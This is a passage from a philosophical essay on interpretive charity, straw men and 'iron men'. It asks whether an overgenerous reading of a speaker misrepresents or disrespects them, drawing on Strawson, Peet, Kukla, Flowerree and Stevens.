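A defender of charity might say that these historians broke Govier's rule, since moderate charity applies only when the text supports two readings equally. Stern doubts that this rule protects the author as much as it seems to. An interpreter who finds a plain statement implausible can suggest that it was hyperbole or sloppy phrasing. The statement now has two possible readings, and the interpreter can charitably choose the sensible one. But the only reason to suspect hyperbole was that the statement seemed implausible, so the interpreter has used charity to create the ambiguity as well as to resolve it. Authors do sometimes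 exaggerate or joke, as in the line about licensing the wind, but an interpreter who suspects this needs some evidence besides their own disagreement, such as the author's habits or the tone of the surrounding sentences.

Stern also notes that charitable reading favors obscure writers. If one philosopher writes a paper with a single possible meaning and another writes one with a hundred, a charitable reader will credit the second with the best of the hundred. The reader also loses the chance to ask why the second philosopher wrote so ambiguously, which may be an important question in Nietzsche's case.

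### The iron man and what it costs the critic

A flattering report can also harm people other than the speaker. In *Straw Men, Iron Men, and Argumentative Virtue*, Aikin and Casey (2016) call an argument an "iron man" when someone has unduly strengthened it on another person's behalf. An earlier version of their article, *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014), describes a pattern in which one person offers an indefensible argument and a second person answers with a more defensible reconstruction, often for the benefit of an audience.

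Their main example is a television interview from January 2012. Lesley Stahl of *60 Minutes* asked Eric Cantor, a Republican leader in the House, how his party's opposition to tax rises fitted with the fact that Ronald Reagan had raised taxes during a recession. Cantor denied that Reagan had ever done so, and his spokesperson interrupted to say that Stahl had her facts wrong, although she was correct. The blogger Jim Hoft then defended Cantor by accusing Stahl of dishonesty. He pointed out that the top rate of income tax fell from 70 to 28 per cent under Reagan, and said it was absurd to pretend that Reagan's tax increases had equalled his tax cuts.

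Whether Reagan cut taxes overall is a different question from whether he ever raised them, and Hoft concedes Stahl's point when he mentions "tax increases". In the passage that Aikin and Casey quote, Hoft implies that Cantor was talking about the overall effect, without saying so, by treating that effect as an answer to Stahl. Anyone who accepts this reading of Cantor will think that Stahl challenged a reasonable claim with an irrelevant fact. Aikin and Casey conclude that Hoft made a straw man of Stahl by making an iron man of Cantor.

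They give four signs that strengthening an argument is a mistake:

- The rebuilt argument is unlikely to be relevant or successful.
- Improving and answering it would take more time than people have, when more important matters are waiting.
- Taking this speaker seriously would encourage more bad arguments.
- The improvement makes earlier critics look as if they had attacked a straw man.

Only the last of these depends on misrepresentation. The others concern wasted effort and bad incentives, and they would apply even to someone who said the improvements were her own.

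In 2024, critics of the American press made a similar complaint about coverage of Donald Trump. They accused journalists of "sanewashing", or paraphrasing rambling or incoherent speech as if it were an ordinary policy statement. In one much-discussed case that September, an audience member at the Economic Club of New York asked Trump what specific legislation he would advance to make child care affordable. Trump gave a long, winding answer, saying that "child care is child care" and that the money from tariffs would far exceed its cost. Some news reports said that Trump had suggested tariffs could help with the cost of child care.

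Journalists replied that condensing long answers is part of their job, that readers need to know what a candidate proposes, and that they had also reported on how Trump speaks. The reply has some force here, because the paraphrase is close to what Trump said about tariffs. But the paraphrase leaves out that he named no legislation and that listeners had to assemble the proposal from scattered remarks. A report can get a speaker's position roughly right and still give a false impression of how well he understands or can explain it, which may matter to voters as much as the position. Such a report also creates the problem that Aikin and Casey describe, because people who complained that the answer was incoherent will seem unfair to anyone who has read only the summary.

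One example can't show how common this was, or that Trump benefited more than others. Reporters tidy up nearly everyone's speech, so a fair measurement would compare paraphrases with full transcripts for several politicians whose answers were equally unclear.

### Absurd beliefs with a social use

The opposite worry arises in anthropology, where an absurd statement may be what needs explaining. Gellner's *Concepts and society* (1970, first printed in 1962) discusses how to apply functionalism, which explains a practice by what it does for the society that has it, to concepts and beliefs. Gellner objected to colleagues who kept adding context to seemingly illogical statements from another culture until they made sense.

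Gellner invented a society whose members use the word "boble" both for people who are brave, upright and generous and for anyone who holds a certain privileged position. A charitable anthropologist might report that the word simply has two meanings. Gellner thought that this would misdescribe the society, because its members treat "boble" as one concept, and that confusion lets the privileged enjoy the prestige of virtues they needn't practise. An anthropologist who separates the two meanings can no longer explain how the word benefits the privileged.

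Gellner's real example came from Berber tribes in Morocco, who held that God selects certain holy men. He argued that the tribespeople select these men themselves, by treating some candidates as holy and not others. The arrangement depends on their not seeing it this way, because a holy man would have less authority to settle his neighbours' quarrels if they knew they had appointed him. If an anthropologist translated "God chose him" as "the community accepts him", she would make the statement true but leave out the belief that gives the man his authority.

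Asad (1986), in *The Concept of Cultural Translation in British Social Anthropology*, accuses Gellner of replacing people's meanings in another way. On Asad's reading, Gellner holds that when the tribesman speaks of the voice of God, his words really mean the voice of the people. The anthropologist then supplies a meaning that the tribesman never expressed and might well reject. This objection is serious if Gellner was saying what the tribesman means, but much weaker if he was saying only what the tribesman's belief does. People are often wrong about the effects of their beliefs, and an observer can describe those effects without changing what anyone meant.

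Asad quotes a warning from Mary Douglas that bears on the same distinction. Douglas worked out the cosmology she thought a people's practices implied, but wrote that an anthropologist does a culture "great violence" by seeming to present this as a philosophy its members consciously hold. She said that none of the Lele, who live in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, had ever explained to her the metaphysics she found in their pangolin cult. Asad still objected to calling such patterns "meanings", because he thought anthropologists should describe and analyse a pattern nobody has expressed rather than translate it.

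### Would the speaker recognise it?

Stern mentions a standard test for historical interpretation, which is whether the author would recognise the thoughts as her own. This suggests that a reading misrepresents a speaker exactly when the speaker would not recognise it as theirs. That criterion would explain what is wrong with reporting Spinoza as a believer in the separation of church and state. But it is correct only if speakers would reject every misrepresentation and accept every accurate report.

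The best-known rule of this kind for live debate comes from Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical psychologist who studied conflict. In *Fights, Games, and Debates* (1960), he proposed that each side state the other's position to the other's satisfaction before arguing against it. He took the idea from the psychotherapist Carl Rogers and hoped that people who felt understood would be less defensive and more willing to listen. Daniel Dennett later advised critics to restate a position so well that its holder says, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way."

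This is a good rule of conduct and will catch most straw men, but it is much worse at catching iron men, because someone who wishes they had thought of putting it that way may be admitting that they hadn't thought it. Aikin and Casey describe a student, Alfredo, who finds John Rawls's "original position" impossible. In this thought experiment, people choose principles of justice without knowing who they are, and Alfredo asks how we could know what would interest us if we knew nothing about ourselves. His professor replies that Alfredo is suggesting Rawls overlooks how our social relations make us who we are. Aikin and Casey think it a stretch to say Alfredo meant this, but they approve of the reply because it shows him how to improve his contributions.

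Suppose Alfredo replies, "Yes, exactly." He has now recognised as his own a thought that the professor gave him. He may sincerely hold it from then on, in which case the professor's sentence accurately describes what he thinks at the end of the class but still misdescribes his remark. Speakers can also accept a version that is worse than their own. Stevens argues that straw men sometimes fool their victims, such as people who have forgotten part of the case they made earlier.

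Speakers also reject accurate reports of what they said. The woman who told her brother to put the milk back in the oven might wrongly insist that she said "fridge". She meant that, but he would not misrepresent her by reporting that she said "oven". A politician may disown a rash remark out of embarrassment, and a scholar may forget having defended a view that she now finds silly.

Some rejections deserve more weight. A critic might show by a long argument that one of Nietzsche's claims implies that it is a fact that there are no facts. If Nietzsche had never followed the argument, he could fairly deny that he believed this. But as Stern points out, the absurdity of the consequence is also poor evidence that he didn't make the claim, because philosophers often hold views without seeing what follows from them.

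The test works better if we ask whether the speaker, remembering her words and answering honestly, would have agreed at the time that this was what she meant. The woman at breakfast would have accepted the reading about the fridge but not the one about the sink. Alfredo, asked before the professor spoke, would probably have said that he hadn't thought about social relations at all. The revised test gives the right answers because it directly concerns what the speaker meant. A speaker's agreement is then evidence for a reading, often the best available, but it doesn't make the reading accurate.

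When a speaker is dead or will never see what is written about him, an interpreter has to imagine whether he would accept her reading, and she can easily change too much about him in doing so. Asad quotes the anthropologist David Pocock, who defended E. E. Evans-Pritchard's model of political life among the Nuer of South Sudan as "potentially acceptable to the Nuer in some ideal situation", in which they would take a sociologist's interest in their own society. Asad answers that a Berber who accepted Gellner's account in such a situation would have given up his own faith and way of life, and turned into "something coming to resemble Professor Gellner". An interpreter may imagine a speaker with a better memory and no reason to lie, but if she also gives him her own beliefs, she learns nothing about him from his agreement. Spinoza might have come to favour the separation of church and state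 if he had lived through the next three centuries, but he did not defend it in 1670.

### Borrowing openly from past authors

People can still use old books for new purposes. Melamed admires deliberate anachronism in Shakespeare's Roman plays and thinks it could be fruitful in philosophy too. Stern accepts both historical reading and reading for useful ideas, provided that the interpreter makes clear which she is doing. In *How Should We Interpret Dead Philosophers?*, Stern imagines two books about Mary Wollstonecraft, one that sets out what she thought and another that adapts her ideas for contemporary feminism by filling gaps and playing down what is out of date. Stern would want to read both, but can't imagine anyone wanting the second book in the cover of the first.

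Melamed gives another reason to want the first book, even for readers who care only about philosophy. Living philosophers can already supply the fashionable views. He reads Spinoza for well-argued positions that he believes are wrong, since these are most likely to make him question what he takes for granted. An updated Spinoza is less useful for this, even if the author clearly labels him as updated.

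An interpreter who says she is being charitable can still misrepresent a speaker. Jonathan Schaffer distinguishes the view that the universe is the only basic thing, on which all its parts depend, from the more radical view that it is the only concrete thing. He prefers to read Spinoza, Hegel and others as holding the first view if the texts can sustain it, "on the grounds of interpretive charity". Schaffer tells readers how he chose, but he is still making a claim about what Spinoza thought, and Melamed objects that Spinoza repeatedly treats parts as prior to wholes. To avoid the objection, Schaffer would have to present the view as one that Spinoza's work suggests, whether or not Spinoza held it.

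Stern wonders why interpreters who don't much care what Nietzsche meant don't publish the ideas as their own, perhaps with an honourable mention for him. He suggests that it may feel safer to attribute them to a famous name. An interpreter who labels her reconstruction as such gives up that protection and has to defend the ideas herself.

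## Why such a reading may also be disrespectful

A reader can misrepresent someone without wronging them. The critic who trusted a misprinted copy of Gold's column got his claim wrong, but Gold would have no reason to resent her once she explained. In 1982 Govier called strong charity condescending but didn't say why. Inaccuracy alone can't be the reason, because honest mistakes are also inaccurate and they aren't condescending.

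Suppose a town council asks residents what to do about traffic in the high street. Martin writes, "Close it to all cars, permanently." Ruth, the official who summarises the replies, thinks a total ban is absurd and expects the councillors to laugh at it. She wants them to take Martin seriously, so she writes in the summary, which he never sees, that he would like less traffic.

Suppose Dev is taking an oral exam in history and gives a muddled answer about the causes of a war. His examiner treats it as a subtle point about trade and gives him a high mark. Dev had no such point in mind, but the mark gets him a scholarship.

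If Ruth and the examiner did more than make mistakes, three accounts of what they did are plausible. They may have stopped treating the speaker as someone to reason with, ignored his authority to settle what he meant, or taken away his voice.

### Managing a speaker instead of reasoning with him

In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson observed that if someone treads on my hand, it may hurt as much whether he did it by accident or out of contempt, but I will resent the contempt in a way that I don't resent the accident. He added that the injury in deliberate rudeness or insult lies mainly or entirely in the attitude itself. So two misreadings could do a speaker the same practical harm, and only one of them might be an insult.

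Strawson distinguished two kinds of excuse. When someone says "He didn't realise" or "He was pushed", we stop resenting the injury but still regard the man as fully responsible for what he does. When someone says "He's only a child", we see the person himself differently. We then move from what Strawson called the participant attitude, the ordinary involvement of people who can resent, thank and forgive one another, towards the objective attitude. Someone who takes the objective attitude sees the other person as something "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". He may feel fear, pity or even some kinds of love, but not resentment or gratitude. If his attitude is wholly objective, he can talk and negotiate with the other person but only pretend to reason with him.

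Strawson's contrast fits some charitable readings well, though he was not writing about interpretation. Say a man announces at dinner that the council is poisoning the water, and his daughter tells the guests, "Dad means the pipes are old." She is just explaining him if she believes that, but if she knows he meant poison, she is managing him, because she neither disputes the claim nor asks why he believes it. She needn't think he is mad to do this. Strawson noted that people can take the objective attitude towards normal adults too, as a refuge from the strains of involvement, as an aid to policy or out of curiosity. The daughter wants a quiet dinner, and Ruth wants a summary that will persuade the councillors.

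The obvious objection is that a charitable reader credits the speaker with good reasons, which looks like the participant attitude at its best. In *Charity Goes Deep*, Avramides (2025) agrees with Davidson that charity is not optional. Since we need charity to understand a speaker at all, it can hardly be a way of giving up on reasoning with him. A reader who attributes an odd remark to neurosis seems much closer to the people Strawson had in mind.

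This objection shows that charity is not disrespectful in itself, but the daughter's reading may still be. She already assumes that her father is reasonable about nearly everything, yet she interprets whatever he says about the water so that it can't count as a mistake. She can't reason with him about his claim while refusing to accept that he is making it.

Strawson's contrast only partly explains why an overgenerous reading may be disrespectful. The objective attitude is often harmless, and Strawson said it doesn't altogether exclude the participant attitude. Gellner could study what the Berbers' belief in holy men did for their society and also argue with a Berber about God. And not all overgenerous readers take the objective attitude. Curley and Walski argue with Spinoza as a fellow philosopher. If they have misread him, they are answering views he didn't hold, but they are still treating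 him as someone to reason with. The charge fits readers like the daughter, who see what a speaker meant and decide not to deal with it.

### Who settles what a speaker meant

When people disagree about what a remark meant, they usually ask the person who made it. This suggests that speakers have special authority to settle what they meant, and that a reader who ignores this authority wrongs them.

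That standing has limits. In Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, Humpty Dumpty says "glory", explains that he meant "a nice knock-down argument", and insists that his words mean whatever he chooses. He is plainly wrong about what he said, and he may also be wrong about what he meant. On Grice's definition, which Peet (2017) quotes in *Epistemic Injustice in Utterance Interpretation*, a speaker means something by intending to produce a response in an audience, partly through the audience's recognising that intention. Humpty Dumpty could hardly have expected Alice to understand "glory" in his sense before he explained it.

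Avramides draws on Davidson and Stanley Cavell to show how linguistic competence can be both deeply personal and shared. In *Agency, Power, and Injustice in Metalinguistic Disagreement*, Podosky describes matching words to contents in a particular context as a joint activity. Neither party needs complete control over it, but Podosky argues that a distinctive wrong occurs when prejudice about people's identities gives one speaker more control than he is entitled to.

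People also misspeak, and they can forget or disown what they meant, so they are good witnesses to it but not infallible ones.

If a speaker is only a good witness, though, it is hard to see why ignoring her would be disrespectful. A historian who ignores a good witness is careless, but he doesn't necessarily wrong the witness.

Speakers bear the consequences of what others take them to have said. Peet, following several philosophers of language, points out that people who assert something become answerable for the claim. Describing a road accident doesn't make a witness responsible for the accident, but others may challenge the witness's account and ask for reasons. Someone who is misread may therefore have to defend a claim he never made, and Peet counts this as a harm in itself.

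Speakers have a kind of authority over their claims that doesn't depend on perfect self-knowledge. A speaker can decide what she will stand by now, by clarifying, qualifying or withdrawing her claim, even though she can't change what she meant when she made it. The senators could have ignored William French Smith's comparison between private clubs and tennis teams, or called it silly, but only he could have withdrawn it. Similarly, a friend who correctly predicts that you will apologise to a neighbour isn't entitled to apologise in your name.

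Readers should not attribute a claim to a speaker when they have good reason to think he didn't make it, and they should take his corrections seriously. They don't have to consult him before every interpretation, since that would make conversation impossible, and they don't have to let him dictate how they understand him. A politician who withdraws a threat no longer stands by it, but his critics can still say that he made it.

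### Whose voice gets lost

Misreading can do the most harm to people who have little chance to correct it. The philosopher Miranda Fricker described testimonial injustice, in which prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker too little credibility. Peet argues that prejudice can also affect an earlier step, when the hearer works out what the speaker is saying. In what he calls interpretative injustice, a prejudicial stereotype leads a hearer to attribute to the speaker a message she never intended.

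One of Peet's examples is Amia, who manages a restaurant where the male chefs doubt that a woman can run the place. All her front-of-house staff are women, and she tells her assistant manager, "I need a man." The assistant manager understands that she wants to recruit a man for that team. A chef who overhears thinks she is admitting that she needs a man to take charge. If she explains that she can't just have a team of girls, he may take that as another admission.

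Peet also adapts the trial in Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which a jury convicts Tom Robinson, a black man, of a rape he did not commit. Peet imagines Robinson explaining that he visited his accuser because "she seemed vulnerable". He means that she needed help, but prejudiced listeners take him to mean that she was an easy target. When he tries to clarify, they think he is backtracking. Peet adds that if hearers regularly interpret members of a group uncharitably, the group's members will seem to say more false or foolish things, and the hearers will think they have good reason to trust the group less.

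There is some experimental evidence that identity affects interpretation. Peet cites a study by Alison Brooks and colleagues in which people rated identical business pitches as more persuasive, factual and logical when men gave them. He infers that listeners took the same script to mean different things, perhaps hearing "we aim to achieve" as "we will" from a man and "we would like to" from a woman. But the listeners may have understood both the same way and trusted the women less. Peet also reports more direct evidence from an experiment in which listeners were quicker to work out that "nails" referred to fingernails when they heard the sentence in a female voice. This shows that hearers use a speaker's identity to choose between meanings, although it doesn't show how often they choose wrongly.

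The hearers in Peet's two stories think badly of the speaker, unlike a charitable reader. But a reading can also weaken a speaker by making her sound nicer. Townsend's *Discursive Injustice and the Speech of Indigenous Communities* sets out a case from Kukla's (2014) *Performative Force, Convention, and Discursive Injustice*. Celia is a factory manager whose job requires her to give orders to a mostly male workforce. She uses the standard words for giving orders, but the workers treat them as requests because she is a woman. An order from someone with authority creates an obligation, whereas people are free to refuse a request and expect thanks if they grant it. The workers therefore often ignore Celia without making excuses, and when they comply they think her ungrateful. Kukla's workers are hostile, but a friendlier man might make the same mistake out of charity, because he thinks it more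 gracious for a woman to make a request than to give an order.

Kukla calls this discursive injustice. Members of a disadvantaged group are systematically unable to do something with words that they are entitled to do, and end up doing something that weakens their position further. On Kukla's view, hearers' responses help determine what a speaker has done, so Celia really does make requests, whatever she intends. McDonald (2020), in *Your word against mine*, defends the rival view that the speaker fixes which act she might perform and the hearer only determines whether it succeeds. On this view, Celia tried to give an order and failed. If Kukla is right, it is odd to say that the workers misread her, since they are correct about what she ended up doing. On both views, however, she meant to give an order and was entitled to, and the workers' response prevented her.

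Townsend finds the same pattern at Uluru, a sandstone monolith in central Australia. The Aṉangu, its legal owners since 1985, regard it as sacred and forbid visitors to climb it. In a 2004 visitors' guide, one of their elders wrote, "You shouldn't climb it!" Until the climbing route closed in 2019, tour companies and many visitors treated such statements as requests to respect the local culture, which people could grant or refuse. Some visitors may have understood the prohibition and not cared. One remarked that the rock was Australia's and "not theirs", rejecting the owners' authority more than misunderstanding their words. The park also maintained the handrails and put up signs saying the climb was open, so even visitors willing to obey had reason to think they were free to choose.

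*A structural explanation of injustice in conversations* (Ayala-López, 2018) gives an example in which the softened version could pass for sympathy. In 2014 the Spanish Supreme Court advertised an open day with banners showing a nearly naked woman, taken from a painting in the building. A group of women judges wrote to the court's president that using such an image to promote an activity was discriminatory. Two newspapers reported that the advertisement had upset women judges, which replaced a claim that readers could assess with a description of the judges' feelings.

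Ayala-López suggests asking whether hearers would have made the same mistake if the speaker had belonged to a more privileged group. Typically they would not have, but Ayala-López argues that the cause is norms about what different people can do with their words, not bias in hearers' minds. If that is right, a reporter who respected the judges and sympathised with them could still have written that headline. Strawson's contrast would not explain what was wrong with it, because the reporter need not have taken an objective attitude to the judges.

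### Who receives charity and who has to give it

Power also affects who gets a charitable reading. In *The Charitability Gap*, Lockard (2023) argues that academic philosophers tend to read some people charitably and to expect charity from others. She is most concerned with calls for charity towards authors criticised as racist or sexist. In these cases the critic, who is often already marginalised, has to give the author the benefit of the doubt.

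Lockard thinks such calls for charity lead critics to keep quiet. She uses Kristie Dotson's term "testimonial smothering" for when people hold back testimony because they expect their audience to misunderstand it in harmful ways. Reading one person charitably can therefore silence another. Lockard still hesitates to abandon charity, because she thinks rejecting it outright would commit philosophers to what she calls a politics of purity. To establish how much an author's standing affects how charitably philosophers read them, someone would have to compare how philosophers treat similar passages by authors with different standing.

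In *Interpretation under Oppression*, Flowerree attacks the moral case for charity more directly. Thomas Aquinas argued that thinking ill of someone without sufficient cause injures him, so we should interpret whatever is doubtful about him for the best, even though we will sometimes be wrong. Flowerree objects that this argument considers only the person being interpreted. If a congregant accuses a pastor of abuse, a listener can't read both of them as favourably as possible. Accusing or doubting a powerful man is also risky, so people tend to call for charity towards him and forget it when they interpret someone of lower status.

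Flowerree's main example is the response to Christine Blasey Ford, who testified in 2018 that Brett Kavanaugh, then a nominee to the US Supreme Court, had sexually assaulted her when they were in high school. Kavanaugh denied it. Some people said, "I believe she believes he sexually assaulted her." This seems charitable because it treats her as honest and coherent, but it denies that she knew the central thing she had come to say. Flowerree argues that the most charitable response would have been to believe her, and that the imbalance of power kept people from seeing this as an option. Calling her mistaken brought little extra blame on her and had no downside for the speaker. Flowerree says this kind of response also helps keep victims from getting justice and discourages others from coming forward.

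People who said this did not misrepresent Blasey Ford's testimony. They knew she had named Kavanaugh, and they thought she was wrong. Witnesses can be sincere and mistaken, so whether this judgment about her credibility was unjust depends partly on their grounds for it. Flowerree's argument counts most strongly against people who chose this response to avoid deciding between her and Kavanaugh, and then thought of it as a kindness to her.

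Flowerree does not think that distributing charity more evenly would be enough, because charitable readers would still neglect third parties and measure everyone by their own idea of what is sensible. Flowerree proposes that interpretation should aim at justice instead, taking account of everything morally relevant in the situation. Flowerree uses "interpreting" to mean settling on a description to act on, whether or not one believes it. That makes sense for someone deciding whether to leave a date with a man she finds creepy, since she can reasonably protect herself without being sure about him. It is less suitable for reporting what someone meant, because danger to other people is a reason for caution but isn't evidence about what anyone's words mean.

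If a reading is disrespectful because it deepens a disadvantage through loss of voice, nobody could disrespect a well-known columnist like Gold in this way. Dominik (2025) argues that interpretive injustice need not be systematic and that members of dominant groups can suffer it too. He defines it as interpreting an utterance with the interpretive resources of a different social and linguistic group, despite relevant differences between the two groups. This definition allows that Gold could be wronged, but it risks turning ordinary misunderstandings into injustices. Flowerree remarks that a Southerner's friendliness may bewilder people in an American coastal city without doing anyone deep harm.

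It is more useful to ask who controls the record in a particular exchange. Gold can correct even a famous critic in his next column, but Martin has no way to correct Ruth, even if he is rich and she is a junior official. Belonging to a disadvantaged group matters because it makes this helplessness more common and harder to escape.

### The misreading Martin never discovers

Martin wrote to the council so that the councillors would know that one more resident wanted the street closed. Despite Ruth's good intentions, they don't know it. If she softened twenty similar letters, the councillors would conclude that nobody wanted a ban. Martin has lost his say in the decision, and he can't get it back because he doesn't know he has lost it. He would have lost very little, however, if the council had cancelled the consultation and thrown the summary away unread.

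Even then, Ruth would have attributed to Martin a claim she knew he hadn't made, and given him no chance to object. Forging a signature wrongs its owner even if nobody uses the document. If she had simply misread his handwriting, she would owe him only a correction.

It is harder to say whether Ruth's attitude wronged Martin. She managed him instead of engaging with his proposal, but Strawson was mainly concerned with attitudes that people show one another, and Martin has noticed nothing. Some philosophers hold that we can wrong people just by what we believe about them. In one of their examples, reported by Flowerree, a woman sees wine stains on her alcoholic partner's shirt and asks if he has started drinking again. If he hasn't, they say, her belief wrongs him. Others deny that beliefs can wrong anyone. The standard examples involve unflattering beliefs. Ruth's summary flatters Martin,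 but she wrote it because she thought his real opinion would only embarrass him. If unspoken disdain can wrong a person, Ruth's does. The complaint about his standing doesn't need that disputed premise, because Ruth acted in his name.

### The misreading that helps Dev

Nobody has silenced Dev. Peet says an overly charitable reading can harm the competitors of the person who receives it, though it isn't clear that it directly harms that person. He suggests that philosophers at prestigious universities may get more generous readings than others, who then find it harder to advance. In the same way, a candidate who gave an equally muddled answer but got a low mark has a complaint against the examiner, and so does whoever came second for the scholarship. Loss of voice explains their complaints better than it explains any complaint Dev might have.

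Whether the examiner stopped reasoning with Dev depends on why she gave him the mark. If she sincerely thought he was making the point about trade, she took him seriously and made a mistake. If she saw the muddle and decided he was too fragile to hear about it, she was handling him rather than reasoning with him. Her kindness doesn't show otherwise, since Strawson allowed that the objective attitude can include pity. Dev might well be grateful for the scholarship and still resent her reason for the mark.

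Dev also has a smaller complaint about how he was treated as a speaker. If the examiner had asked, "Do you mean that they were competing for trade?", he could have said no, or adopted the idea and taken responsibility for it from then on. If she knew he hadn't made the point and credited him with it anyway, he may have to defend it when a tutor asks about his excellent answer. Most people in his position would happily overlook this, but it is up to Dev whether to drop the complaint, and he can't decide until someone tells him what she did.

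## The reply that respect requires charity

Suppose Martin goes to a public meeting about the high street and says, "Close it to all cars, permanently. My daughter walks to school along it." Ruth answers that the council can't shut a main road for the sake of one child. She responds to his actual proposal, instead of replacing it with a milder one as she did in her summary, but she doesn't try to find out why he thinks his daughter's walk matters. In *Charity for Moral Reasons?*, Stevens argues that a reply like this is itself disrespectful, and that people who argue have a moral duty to interpret each other charitably.

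The duty is "pro tanto", meaning that it always counts but other duties can outweigh it. It holds between people who are arguing with each other, so it doesn't cover someone reading David Hume at home. Listeners should assume that the speaker has reasons that are good enough to support the claim, given the speaker's own view of the world, and that this view has some merit. Govier's moderate charity is less demanding, since listeners presume only that the speaker is trying to offer good reasons.

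### Pretending to argue

Stevens's main argument has five steps:

1. To respect people's dignity is, in part, to treat them as beings who have reasons, act on them and understand the reasons of others, and who are one another's equals in this.
2. Nobody has to argue with everyone. But a person who freely starts an argument at least claims to be weighing the other side's reasons along with her own.
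3. People often express their reasons badly, so a speaker gets a real hearing only if the listener puts enough effort into interpreting him.
4. A listener who refuses to make that effort is only pretending to argue. She accepts the speaker's serious attention and gives none in return.
5. The pretence humiliates the speaker, because she treats her own reasons and standing as more important than his.

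Stevens rejects Johnson's view that critics needn't be very charitable to people who reason loosely, because a clumsy speaker has the same dignity as an eloquent one. Many people argue sloppily because they can't do better. She makes exceptions for internet trolls and for capable speakers who don't bother to be clear.

Step 4 is the most doubtful. As Stevens pointed out against Govier, someone can take the first reading that comes to mind and still argue in good faith. If Ruth sincerely thought Martin was asking a favour for his child, she listened badly, but she wasn't pretending. The charge of humiliation applies to listeners who suspect there is more to understand and decline to look for it, or who would have looked if a more important person had been speaking.

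For readers who don't accept a strict duty to respect dignity, Stevens adds an argument from harm. She cites psychological research suggesting that people feel like valued members of a community when others invite them to argue and make a sincere effort to understand them. They react badly when they realise the invitation was empty. People may also need influence over a decision to protect their interests, and letting them speak without trying to understand them gives them no more influence than letting them vote without counting their votes.

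Martin's feelings are hurt only if he notices, and if Ruth nods warmly he may go home content. He loses influence either way. But the comparison with voting is also an objection to Ruth's earlier summary, in which she in effect counted Martin's vote for a different motion. Having a voice requires that others understand you correctly, so this argument supports charity only where charity helps them understand.

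### Listening to people who lack the words

Charity may help most when speakers can't yet say what they mean. Miranda Fricker uses the term "hermeneutical injustice" for cases where prejudice has left a society without the concepts a marginalised group needs to make sense of a harmful experience. Before there was a term for sexual harassment, a woman harassed at work might have struggled to explain what was wrong, even to herself. Fricker's remedy is to cultivate a virtue of sensitive listening.

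In *Speak No Evil*, Beverley turns this virtue into more specific responsibilities. When someone has trouble putting an experience into words, the listener should not infer that the person is confused. Under Beverley's principle of CHARITY, the listener should also use good listening strategies, such as keeping quiet, noticing the speaker's silences and letting the speaker direct the conversation. Listeners who lack these skills should learn them for next time. How much a listener must do depends on the harm at stake, what the listener can do and how great a burden it would be. Someone who doesn't know how to help should hold back rather than risk making things worse.

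In one of Beverley's examples, a doctoral student comes to an adviser hoping to think aloud about a chapter, and the adviser immediately offers a nearly complete plan. The student must now either work on that plan or explain why not, and the student's own ideas never come up.

Another example concerns W. E. B. Du Bois, who as a boy wondered why white children treated him differently. On Beverley's reading, he considered whether they were cleverer or better at sport, ruled this out by excelling at both, and concluded that the reason was the colour of his skin. Beverley imagines him confiding instead in a white adult, who offers the usual explanations. These could have hidden the true one because they would have sounded complete and come from someone with authority. Du Bois would have spent the conversation explaining why they were inadequate.

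The imagined adult is trying to make sense of what the boy says, and may well be kind. Under Beverley's CHARITY, listeners should therefore withhold the kind of repair that strong charity recommends. This duty is most plausible when speakers are struggling and might defer to the listener. William Gold had a newspaper column and all the vocabulary he needed, so his readers had no special reason to withhold their suggestions.

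### Toxic charity and the speaker's point of view

Stevens bases the duty of charity on respect, so she has to answer Govier's complaint that charity can itself be disrespectful. She accepts the complaint. She calls it "toxic charity" when an interpreter replaces a speaker's reasons with ones that suit the interpreter. Stevens thinks this can be even more humiliating than making no effort to be charitable, because the interpreter has assumed that the speaker's reasons need changing before they are worth considering. She also describes "lazy charity", in which someone interprets an argument generously to avoid answering it. The daughter who told her guests that Dad meant the pipes were old came close to this.

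Stevens's solution is to judge the strength of a reading by the speaker's standards instead of the interpreter's. The interpreter should set her own opinions aside as far as she can and look for the speaker's reasons as he sees them. She shouldn't speculate about the hidden causes of his opinion, because she is looking for the reasons he is trying to give.

Lewiński considers it methodologically suspicious to search for what an arguer "really just means", since only the arguer has direct access to that meaning. He thinks analysts should instead work out what people have publicly committed themselves to. Stevens replies that the search is difficult but not suspicious, and that people who share a background can often succeed with a little effort.

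Stevens concedes that nobody can fully adopt another person's point of view, and that listeners change arguments just by responding to them. A frown or a helpful suggestion may lead a speaker to alter his reasoning without noticing. A listener with a social advantage can flatten someone else's reasoning by accident. She therefore wants interpreters to offer their readings aloud and invite corrections wherever possible. If Ruth had done this with her summary, Martin could have told her that he did want a total ban.

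### One argument read with egocentric, emic and complex charity

By 2025 Stevens had concluded that taking the speaker's point of view isn't enough. In *Avoiding Toxic Charity in Argumentation*, she argues that listeners owe it to a speaker to understand what the speaker takes to be a reason and to seriously consider whether it is one.

These can differ, as in an example she borrows from the literature on reasons. You have angered a poisonous snake in the desert and believe running will save your life, but the snake attacks moving targets, so you ought to stand still. Given what you believe, it makes sense to run. Someone who understands this knows why you are running, but hasn't yet asked whether running is a good idea.

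Stevens uses the term "egocentric charity" for seeking the reading that is strongest from the interpreter's point of view. Suppose Ruth, who is worried about air pollution, tells the meeting that Martin has made a good point about exhaust fumes near the school. Martin said nothing about fumes. The argument is respectable, but Ruth could have made it without him, and if his own reason was better, nobody will hear it.

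Emic charity means looking for the reading that is strongest from the speaker's own point of view. Stevens takes the word from anthropology, where an emic description shows how a practice makes sense to the people involved. Ruth gathers from Martin's other remarks that evening that he thinks streets belong first to people on foot, and that a child of ten should be able to get around town alone. If he is right, his daughter represents everyone the cars have driven off the street, and a total ban is a natural conclusion. Ruth says, "I can see why you feel that way," and calls the next speaker.

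Ruth now understands Martin's argument but has treated it only as information about Martin. In Stevens's terms, she has made him an object of inquiry instead of a partner in it, which is close to what Strawson called the objective attitude. An anthropologist who wanted only to describe Martin's outlook could stop here without wronging him, but Ruth is supposed to be working out with him what to do about the street.

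Complex charity combines the two in sequence. Ruth starts with Martin's point of view and looks for something in it that she shares. She, too, thinks a child of ten should be able to walk to school alone. She then asks whether his argument, as he meant it, gives her a reason to close the street. It gives her a reason to keep cars out while children are about but not, as far as she can see, at midnight. She could remove this difficulty by taking "permanently" to mean "every school day", but she now knows he didn't mean that, so she raises the difficulty with him as an objection. Martin may reply that a street open to cars at night will continue to be designed for cars.

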